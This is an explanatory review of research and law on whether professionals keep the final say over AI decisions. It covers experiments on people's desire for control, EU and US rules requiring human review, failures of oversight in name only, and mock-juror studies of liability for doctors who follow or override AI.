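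A desire for authorship, or for some other form of control, is a more plausible explanation than participants thinking they could correct the algorithm's errors. Someone who seriously distrusts a forecast should want to change it a lot, but a small adjustment was enough to win many people over. This suggests that letting people make small adjustments could satisfy many of them while doing only limited damage to a good forecast. The idea is harder to apply to yes/no decisions, because a radiologist can't slightly change a finding that there is no clot the way a loan officer can move a predicted default rate from 8% to 9%.

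The right to override can also make people more likely to use an algorithm at all. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* reports an experiment in which participants competing on price could hand their pricing to a self-learning algorithm. Between 45% and 86% did so, and significantly more delegated when they could override its decisions. A hospital that wants its doctors to adopt an AI might therefore do well to leave them the final say. The benefit of wider use could outweigh the harm from bad overrides if there were few enough of them.

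Many people are willing to use algorithms. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* summarises work with Lara Suraci, Robin Cubitt and Chris Starmer on lottery choices, in which most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximised their average winnings. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that tried to infer what they would want from their own earlier choices, so making an algorithm more personal won't always make it more acceptable. People may have found it easier to hand over a decision when the algorithm had a simple goal that they understood. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) also found limited evidence that people avoid algorithms by default, in three experiments with 841 people on financial and romantic decisions. Participants cared about both how much say they kept and how much they stood to gain, and the balance depended on the kind of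 decision.

The largest attempt to reconcile these findings is a meta-analysis of 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants, by Xin Qin of Sun Yat-sen University and colleagues. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025), people tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans at the task and did not think the task required attention to them as individuals. If either condition failed, they preferred a human. This would explain why people readily consult AI about stock trends but often want a human doctor to look at a skin lesion, even when the AI is more accurate. People also showed more appreciation of AI in studies that measured attitudes than in those that measured behaviour, which is another reason to be careful with surveys.

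The meta-analysis and the control experiments mostly measure different things. A patient choosing between an AI and a human doctor gives up the diagnosis either way, so a wish to decide for herself gives her little reason to prefer one. For a doctor choosing between the AI's judgment and her own, that wish matters, as does her opinion of the AI. She may also believe that her patients need individual attention, as many clinicians said in interviews. This suggests that doctors could be more reluctant than patients to let an AI decide, even if both groups think equally well of it.

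### Working alongside an AI

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, studied what people want from an AI partner when the two share a task but act independently. They used a computer game in which a person and an AI each steered a marker around a circular area to catch moving targets worth up to 15 points. The person clicked on a target and the computer worked out the best route to it. Each target could be caught only once, by either player, and the aim was the highest combined score.

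The analysis covered 287 American adults recruited online. Each played three-minute games with two of five AI partners, first with a limit of either five or 15 targets on screen, chosen at random, and then with the other limit. After playing with both partners at each limit, participants rated them on eight questions and chose the one they preferred. The researchers changed the partners' colours halfway through so that participants would judge them afresh.

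All five partners used the same basic algorithm, which planned up to three catches ahead, but they differed in how they accounted for the person. The table describes each partner and gives the share of pairings in which participants preferred it.

| AI partner | What it did | Preferred, up to 5 targets | Preferred, up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Took no notice of which target the person was chasing | 20% | 23% |
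| Omit | Left alone the person's target and any others on the way to it | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but stayed in the half of the area away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but paused between targets for about as long as the person did | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but went for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

Participants clearly disliked the Ignorant partner, although it scored more points than any other partner. Its teams did best when targets were scarce, with Omit's teams close behind. When targets were plentiful, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The Ignorant partner often took targets that people were already chasing, which partly explains its high score and why people scored less with it than with any other partner. One participant praised a different partner because it "would get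 out of the way and let me grab the target".

To find out what drove these choices, Mayer and colleagues modelled the odds of preferring one partner over another from the differences between the two. They measured the evidence for each predictor with a Bayes factor, which is above 1 if the data support including the predictor and below 1 if they don't. When targets were scarce, the strongest objective predictor was the number of targets the AI took from the person, with a Bayes factor of about 8,000. The gap between the person's score and the AI's also mattered, with Bayes factors of 7 when targets were scarce and 272 when they were plentiful. Participants preferred partners whose scores were close to their own, and minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it.

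Being outscored and having targets taken predicted which partner people chose, but the scores themselves did not clearly do so. The Bayes factors for the scores were between about 0.8 and 1.4. Mayer and colleagues conclude that performance did not drive people's preferences, which is a little too strong, because by their own standard a factor has to fall below one-third to count as moderate evidence of no effect.

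Participants also had little reason to care about the scores. They received $5 for taking part, so choosing a pleasant partner over an effective one did not reduce their pay. The experiment therefore shows what people liked but, unlike the quiz experiment, does not measure how much they would give up for it.

The results for the Omit partner are the most encouraging for designers. It left the person's intended target alone, people liked it, and the team lost little or nothing. But it could do this because there were usually other targets to catch. A radiologist and an AI reading the same scan have to reach one diagnosis, so if they disagree, one has to give way. Nobody in the game had the final say, so the experiment can't show whether people would have accepted being overruled by a considerate AI, or would have overruled it wisely themselves.

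In a similar experiment, players' pay did depend on the score. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and may communicate only through a few permitted hints. Each person played four games with each of two AI partners from a pool of eight. They earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a financial reason to prefer partners who helped them score well. But the correlation between the score and their ratings of the partner's teamwork was only 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 after the researchers excluded a partner that played at random. At 0.20, the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

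Obvious blunders seemed to matter more. Participants could press a button when they thought their partner had made a questionable move. Of the presses that came after the AI played a card, 43% followed a card that it had enough information to identify as unplayable. Such moves were rare when the AIs played with each other. This fits the finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it err. A hospital could therefore switch to a more accurate AI and find that its doctors liked it less, if its remaining errors looked more foolish.

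### How far this applies to professionals

These experiments relied on students and other volunteers, who weren't risking a professional licence or answering to a patient or client. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) reports an experiment whose participants were closer to the professionals who make high-stakes decisions. They were 74 doctors, nurses, paramedics and trainees with experience of diabetic patients, though 60 were still in their twenties. Each had ten minutes to improve the data used to train a model that predicts type 2 diabetes. Half could choose which variables to include and set limits on their values, while the other half could only choose among automatic corrections.

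Of those with direct control, 84% improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of those using the automatic corrections. The two groups' trust in the system did not differ significantly. Some participants were uneasy about having so much control, and one warned that "incorrect changes can be too risky". Since participants could retrain the model repeatedly to raise its accuracy, some of the gains might not hold up on new patients. Bhattacharya and colleagues also warn that direct control over training data can make a model fit its data too closely.

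The experiment supports the idea that clinicians can contribute useful knowledge to an AI. It provides much less evidence about giving them the final say, because nobody was deciding about a patient. A doctor could be very good at improving a model's training data and still make poor overrides once the model was in use. The researchers also assigned people more or less control, so they did not find out which people wanted control or how much those people valued it.

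It is therefore still uncertain whether professionals value control more or less than students do. Professionals have usually spent years learning to make these decisions and may be blamed if something goes wrong, which could make them value control more. They also have a duty to the people a worse decision would harm, which could make conscientious professionals less willing to keep control for its own sake. The students in the quiz experiment paid for control with their own money, but when a doctor keeps control of a decision that she believes the AI would make better, any resulting harm falls on the patient.

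A radiologist who valued control as much as the average student did, on the lower estimate, would choose her own reading of a scan over the AI's even if she thought the AI was 3 percentage points more likely to be right. Over 1,000 such scans, she would expect to make 30 more errors than the AI.

Radiologists rarely face that choice, however. In the quiz experiment, keeping control meant giving up the partner's answer, but a radiologist who keeps the final say can still see and follow the AI's answer. Wanting control therefore lowers her accuracy only if it leads her to override the AI when she shouldn't.

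Experiments have found that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight, which might be because they like to decide or because they overestimate their own accuracy. The method from the quiz experiment could separate these explanations. After seeing the AI's output, a radiologist would estimate her own and the AI's chances of being right, then make her decision. If she overrode the AI despite rating it more likely to be right, she would be giving up accuracy, by her own estimate, to keep control. If she overrode it because she had wrongly rated herself higher, she would be overconfident.

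## Laws and professional rules that give a person the last decision

Many professionals make the final decision because a law, a regulator or a licensing body requires it. Some rules require a person to make the decision. Others let a machine decide as long as a person can step in and change the result. Many only specify which professional or firm is responsible for the decision, however it was made. These differences affect how to interpret professionals' behaviour, because someone who is legally required to keep the final say isn't expressing a preference by keeping it.

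### Rules that require a person to decide

Health insurers in the United States often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it, and many use software to help. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups.

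The ban does not mention approvals, although the sentence reserving the determination for a clinician could arguably cover them. If software may approve treatment by itself, the clinician sees only the cases in which it recommends refusal, so she can correct wrongful denials but not wrongful approvals. This is reasonable if wrongful denials are much worse than wrongful approvals, because her overrides can then do more good than harm even if most of them are mistaken.

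Other states have passed similar laws. A 2025 Texas law bars companies that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make, "wholly or partly", an adverse determination. In Arizona, since July 2026, an insurer's medical director has had to review each denial based on medical necessity individually, using independent medical judgment. The Arizona rule is stricter about how the clinician decides. A doctor who confirmed a list of computer-generated denials without opening the files could hardly claim to have reviewed each case, though she might argue that she had made each decision.

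People who have the last decision may approve a computer's output without properly reviewing it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The system was a fairly simple matching program, so the problem can arise without advanced AI.

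Canada's directive on automated decision-making requires federal agencies to have a human make the final decision when the likely effects on people are serious. Agencies may fully automate decisions with less serious effects. Green (2021) discusses the directive in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*.

The European Union's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It generally requires a human decision by giving people the right not to be subject to one "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, a human has to intervene only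 if the person asks, and the person can also give their point of view and contest the result.

Under guidance from European data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. Human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation.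 The agency would not owe one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

After this ruling, a decision can fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee handles the last step. The ruling does not set a percentage for how closely a lender must follow the score for Article 22 to apply, but in the setting it concerned, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. A very low override rate could therefore be evidence that the real decision came before the employee's step. The rate alone would be weak evidence, though, because employees would also have little reason to override an accurate score.

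Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed the change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal would replace the general ban with rules that make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions pass a final text.

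### Rules that require a person to be able to intervene

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider (usually the developer) to design a high-risk AI system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias in themselves, "disregard, override or reverse the output", and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

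These rules generally don't require a person to approve each result. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) includes a summary by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, who lists several possible meanings of oversight: approving every output, monitoring and intervening when necessary, limiting the AI to advice, or examining a decision after someone contests it. She points out that Article 14 covers only some of these. Oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but the Act contains few technical specifications, so providers have to work out most of the details.

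The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. For courts, the Act's introductory recitals state that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves, so this sentence supports a judge's final say but doesn't require it.

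As of December 2026, the oversight requirements do not yet apply. The original date for uses such as credit scoring was August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement among the uses affected. The current dates are:

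| High-risk AI system | When the oversight rules apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and recruitment (Annex III) | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, including many medical devices (Annex I) | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after that date |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if unchanged |

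The Act's treatment of older systems leaves a large gap. A private lender could start using a credit-scoring system in November 2027, avoid significant changes to its design, and never have to meet the Act's oversight requirements for it. Article 22 of the GDPR would still protect the individual applicant, but it doesn't require the developer to build a system that an employee can properly question.

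### Rules that only settle who answers

US lending law does not generally require a person to decide on a loan, but it does require lenders to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must usually notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from this duty. A lender therefore can't lawfully use a model to refuse applicants if it can't identify the specific reasons for the refusal, even if the model predicts defaults very accurately.

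Bank regulators have also asked for human judgment about the model itself. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who are independent enough to identify a model's limits and get it changed. These people may prevent thousands of bad decisions by getting the model changed, but the guidance did not give them the final say over individual loans.

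Securities regulators have mostly extended the same approach to AI agents, systems that can take a series of actions on their own. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warned in its oversight report for 2026 about agents that act without human validation and approval. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop but left that decision to them, and its existing supervision rules continued to apply. In June 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a proposed rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for the firm's decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

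US state laws allow only licensed people to practise medicine, so in most settings a doctor has to adopt an AI's diagnosis before it takes effect. Regulators have, however, authorised a few systems to work without a clinician. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who uses AI remains responsible for the care that follows. It said doctors should be able to give a medical rationale for following the AI and should document their reasons for departing from it.

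The advice to document overrides could lead doctors to override AI less often, because writing down a reason takes time and creates a record that a lawyer could use if the AI turns out to have been right. A busy doctor might stop overriding the AI on a hunch, which would probably help but might also let some real errors pass. The records would be very useful to researchers because they would show which reasons tend to lead to correct overrides.

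Medical associations ask for more than most laws require but have less power to enforce it. The American Medical Association's 2024 policy calls for specified points at which a human intervenes in clinical decisions that AI influences, with the doctor's judgment coming earlier when the potential harm is greater. In October 2025, the World Medical Association adopted a statement that uses "physician-in-the-loop" for the principle that a doctor should keep authority over AI in patient care. These statements express what the profession thinks doctors should do, which is partly doctors' collective preference.

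The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) requires lawyers to check AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may use AI to draft a brief but must verify it before filing, because the duties of competence and candour to the court stay with the lawyer. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules that most states have adopted in some form.

### A refused loan

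Suppose a woman in Germany applies online for a loan. A credit agency gives her a low score, and the bank's software rejects her application without any employee looking at it. The bank has made a solely automated decision, so it needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. If the bank almost always follows the agency's score, the agency has probably made an automated decision too and needs its own exception.

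If the bank relies on the contract exception or on the applicant's consent, she can ask for a person to review the refusal. She might explain that the agency has confused her with someone else, or that she missed the payments while she was ill. The score may have left out private information like this. The reviewer must be able to change the result. She can also ask how the system reached the result. In a 2025 case about a phone company that had refused an Austrian woman a contract, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a bare formula is not enough.

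If the same applicant lived in Ohio, federal law would entitle her to the reasons for the refusal but not to a human decision, even if she pointed out a mistake in her credit record and asked the lender to reconsider. A loan officer in Ohio who insists on personally deciding every application does so because the officer prefers it or the lender's policy requires it.

### A denied operation

Suppose a surgeon in California asks an insurer to approve spinal surgery for a patient, and the insurer's AI recommends refusal because similar patients usually recovered with physiotherapy. The insurer cannot lawfully deny the request on that basis alone. A licensed clinician competent to evaluate this kind of back problem must review the patient's own history and decide whether the operation is medically necessary.

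The clinician might find that the patient has already had six months of physiotherapy without improvement, and approve the operation. Or she might agree with the AI, and then the insurer can deny the request and the patient can challenge the denial. In either case, she cannot hand the decision to the AI, even if she believes it judges back operations better than she does.

Which rules apply also depends on who pays for the care. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to handle the paperwork, as many large US employers do. Two patients in California could therefore have the same injury, surgeon and insurer's name on their cards, yet the state's law might protect only one of them. For older people in private Medicare plans, a separate federal rule requires a physician or other appropriate health professional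 to review a denial based on medical necessity.

*Preference* is sometimes the wrong word for why a professional makes the final decision, as with the insurer's clinician. A researcher who found that every such clinician in California made the final decision would learn only that they obeyed the law. To learn what they wanted, the researcher would have to ask whether they would delegate the decision if the law allowed it, or study clinicians where it does. The radiologists who told Cellina and her colleagues that they should have the final say were giving an opinion, but some may have had trouble separating it from the legal duties under which they have always worked.

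The law is much less useful for explaining overrides. These rules can require a clinician to decide, but never to disagree with the AI. The insurer's clinician in California and a radiologist who is free to delegate both choose how often to override it. The rules also don't establish whether those overrides are correct.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies assign them. They often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones. A rule that adds a person may therefore leave the algorithm's errors in place or add new ones.

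Green's second argument is that oversight rules can do harm even when the overseer changes nothing, because they legitimise systems that should not be in use. An agency that wants to use a faulty algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will check every result. The promise makes the algorithm look safe enough to use, and when it hurts someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official. Without the promise, the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

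Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, gives banks a legal incentive to involve an employee in refusals, whether or not she catches any errors. A bank that automates refusals completely needs an exception and may have to offer each applicant a human review. If an employee handles the computer's output before it reaches the customer, the bank can argue that its decisions are no longer solely automated and that neither requirement applies. The guidance against token gestures and the SCHUFA ruling limit this argument, but someone has to complain, and applicants can't easily find out how closely an employee examined their files.

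Green proposes instead that institutions justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. This would shift the burden from officials who have to spot errors one at a time to the agency that chose the system. But the process would be slow, and an agency using its old methods in the meantime might make more errors than the algorithm would have. Green's proposal is for government, so a private hospital or bank would need to adapt it.

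### Oversight in name only

The European Data Protection Supervisor checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes several systems in which people formally had control but seldom used it effectively.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were supposed to validate the notices, but many processed them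 without reviewing them properly because management set targets for the number of notices issued.

From 2017, police officers in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to estimate whether a suspect would reoffend. They kept the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. In Spain, police use a tool called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers accepted its recommendations in 95% of cases.

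The Spanish figure is the hardest to interpret. It means the override rate, *d*, was about 5%, which could be too low, too high or about right. If VioGén was very accurate and officers intervened only when they had decisive information, 5% could be an excellent rate. The EDPS accepts that high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but treats the figure as a reason to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgment. To answer that, an auditor would need to know how often the officers were right when they disagreed with the tool, and how many of its errors they let through.

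The Polish and Australian cases are clearer, though they support only part of Green's argument. They show that oversight fails when managers punish it or leave no time for it, but not that the same advisers and officials would have failed under good conditions.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also describes, comes closer to testing that. In it, 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending made decisions with recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, with recommendations from an AI without that design, or without AI. They were free to reject unfair recommendations but did not reliably do so. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is a concern for banks that rely on loan officers to catch discrimination by an algorithm.

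The EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. This is a strong reason to doubt that the operator can do the checking when they have only the same evidence as the machine and less time to analyse it. It is weaker when the operator has information the machine lacks, as the insurer's clinician did when she learned about the failed physiotherapy.

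### When oversight could work

Defenders of oversight acknowledge most of these failures but blame them on how organisations set up the job. According to Langer and colleagues' summary, Sarah Sterz and her colleagues argue that an overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. The Polish advisers lacked that power in practice, while the Australian officials had it but were given targets that led them to pursue the wrong aim. On this view, a law that grants the authority to override a system provides only part of the power an overseer needs.

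To meet these conditions, the EDPS advises organisations to give reviewers enough time for the kind of decision they are making, and to make sure that nobody suffers for overriding the system. Training should include real examples of the system's failures, because research has found that seeing failures in training can reduce automation bias. When there is time, reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the system's. For the most serious decisions, a second person can judge the case without knowing what the first decided.

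Airport security has a particularly good method for keeping screeners alert. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, then tells the screeners which ones they caught or missed. A hospital could similarly mix old scans that its AI is known to have misread into its radiologists' work. If it also added scans that the AI had read correctly, it could estimate how many AI errors its radiologists catch and how often they reject a correct answer. It would have to keep the test results out of real patients' records.

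Checking every decision may be impractical when thousands are made each day, so some organisations review only a sample. The EDPS warns that this review usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, and that people outside the sample may have no protection from errors in their own cases. A sample can still reveal a pattern that no individual reviewer would notice, such as a model refusing too many applicants from one district. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore recommend several layers of oversight. In their example of an AI that looks for bleeding on brain scans, radiologists review the AI's findings on individual patients, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and safety officers watch for a decline in the AI's performance.

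Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. A person may take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits, find and correct its errors, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. An organisation should decide which of these it expects from its reviewers, because someone who can take over from a crashed system may be unable to spot subtle mistakes in one that appears to be working.

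Gaube and colleagues disagree with Green less than they seem to. They accept that oversight often fails, can introduce errors and biases, and in some situations may not be humanly possible. Green would allow human oversight if an agency had evidence that it worked. They still disagree mainly about who has to prove what, and when. If oversight counts as a safeguard until someone shows that it has failed, organisations can introduce an AI system first and improve the checking later. Many systems now in use would have to wait if someone had to show first that oversight works.

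Current law mostly takes the more permissive approach. California's law requires a competent clinician, and Article 14 will require people who can effectively oversee the system, but neither expressly requires an organisation to measure how often its reviewers' overrides are correct. An insurer could comply with California's law without ever learning whether its clinicians were improving on the AI's recommendations. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. A clinician with too many files and too little time would be in that position, because she would be responsible for denials she had no realistic chance of getting right.

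## Blame, responsibility and the ethical case for a human decision

Many professionals say they want to make the final decision because they will have to answer for the result. Whether having that authority protects them depends on how jurors, patients and colleagues react to the way they use it. Few lawsuits over medical AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have mostly relied on mock jurors, members of the public who read an invented case and judge it as a jury would.

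### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating means a jury would be less likely to hold the doctor liable. The table gives the average ratings from the 1,356 people who passed the comprehension checks.

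| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Unusual | 5.09 | 3.87 |

For either dose, the rating was 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Giving the standard dose rather than the unusual one added only 0.68 points, so following the AI's recommendation protected the doctor more than following normal practice did. In this experiment, a doctor who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave the standard dose got a lower rating (4.55) than one who accepted it (5.09), although a doctor afraid of being sued might expect the standard dose to be safer.

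Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults in 2023 and 2024. They found the same pattern, but it was weaker, and the AI's agreement now added 0.42 points. There was no longer a clear difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. Changes in attitudes to AI or small differences in wording may explain the weaker results.

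Tacconelli and colleagues also tested 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors were more lenient overall than the American public, but they too thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice from the AI (5.31) than to accept it (6.03). Professionals may therefore be judged more leniently by their colleagues than by the public, but their colleagues still judge overriding standard AI advice more harshly than following it.

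Radiologists face a slightly different problem, since what usually gets them sued is something they didn't see. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share of participants who sided with the patient depended on what they had read about the AI:

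| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist's defence benefited only a little when the AI had also missed the bleed, unless participants knew how often it made such mistakes. The harm to her defence when the AI had found the bleed was much greater. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and says that knowing its error rates also makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

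The same group then tested whether it matters how the radiologist arrives at her decision. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the follow-up, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag. Nearly 75% found that she had failed in her duty of care if she had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% if she had read it both before and after. The second reading had not helped the patient, so these jurors were partly judging how careful she had been. A hospital could protect its radiologists by having them read scans twice, but it would have to pay for the extra time.

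### Does liability favour keeping control?

A professional can follow or override the AI, and the AI can be right or wrong, which makes four combinations. The mock-juror experiments described above cover only two of them, because all involve a patient who came to harm.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional follows it** | Usually no harm from the decision, so little reason to sue. No mock-juror evidence. | Moderate blame. Half sided against the radiologist; the cancer doctor scored 5.77 or 5.09. |
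| **Professional overrides it** | Most blame. Nearly 75% sided against the radiologist; the cancer doctor scored 4.55 or 3.87. | Usually a better outcome, so little reason to sue. No mock-juror evidence. |

When a patient is harmed, the doctor faces less blame if she followed the AI. This undermines the argument that professionals should want to decide for themselves because they carry the liability. A doctor who has the final say and overrides a correct AI may face more blame than if there had been no AI. If she only wanted to avoid blame, she might do best to keep the right to override the AI but rarely use it.

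But a doctor's total risk also depends on how often patients come to harm. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is extremely confident the AI's advice will hurt the patient should reject it, because preventing the harm matters more than looking reasonable afterwards.

A radiologist's legal risk probably depends more on which way she overrides the AI than on whether she overrides it. If she wrongly dismisses an AI flag, the patient may suffer brain damage and she may face a hostile jury. If she wrongly confirms one, the patient has some unnecessary tests and probably won't sue. When the AI finds nothing but she suspects a bleed, following the AI is the riskier choice for her. Fear of liability is therefore likely to make radiologists act on any suspicion, whether theirs or the AI's. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, says of flags, "If you disagree with AI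 and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that patients then face anxiety and follow-up tests.

Some of this caution is good for patients. If a missed bleed is four times as bad as a false alarm, a radiologist should dismiss a flag only when she is at least 80% sure it is wrong. A radiologist who is 70% sure and confirms the flag to protect herself is therefore also doing the right thing for the patient, but she would be doing harm if she were 95% sure and still confirmed it.

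Real courts may also be less hostile to overrides than mock jurors. The mock jurors read short descriptions and didn't hear medical experts argue for each side. In England, a judge asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that under this test a doctor is not automatically negligent for refusing to follow a more accurate AI. She thinks the doctor would have to justify the refusal if the doctor could understand why the AI made its recommendation and a body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the National Health Service, had endorsed the tool. The doctor could then point to evidence that the tool works badly for this kind of patient, but general unease about AI would not be enough.

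Judges may soon have to decide such cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 report that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

### What patients and colleagues think

Although jurors may punish doctors for overriding an AI, colleagues may think less of doctors who rely on one. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, had 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals read about a doctor choosing a new drug for a patient with diabetes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the clinicians rated the doctor's clinical skill at 5.93 if the description didn't mention AI, 4.99 if the doctor used generative AI only to verify a decision, and 3.79 if the doctor used it as the main tool for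 the decision.

The same clinicians gave generative AI a mildly positive rating for making clinical assessments more accurate, so they looked down on the doctor for using a tool they considered useful. This gives doctors a reason to keep decisions for themselves even if they believe the AI would help. The survey dates from August and September 2024, and Yang and colleagues expect these attitudes to change as more doctors use AI.

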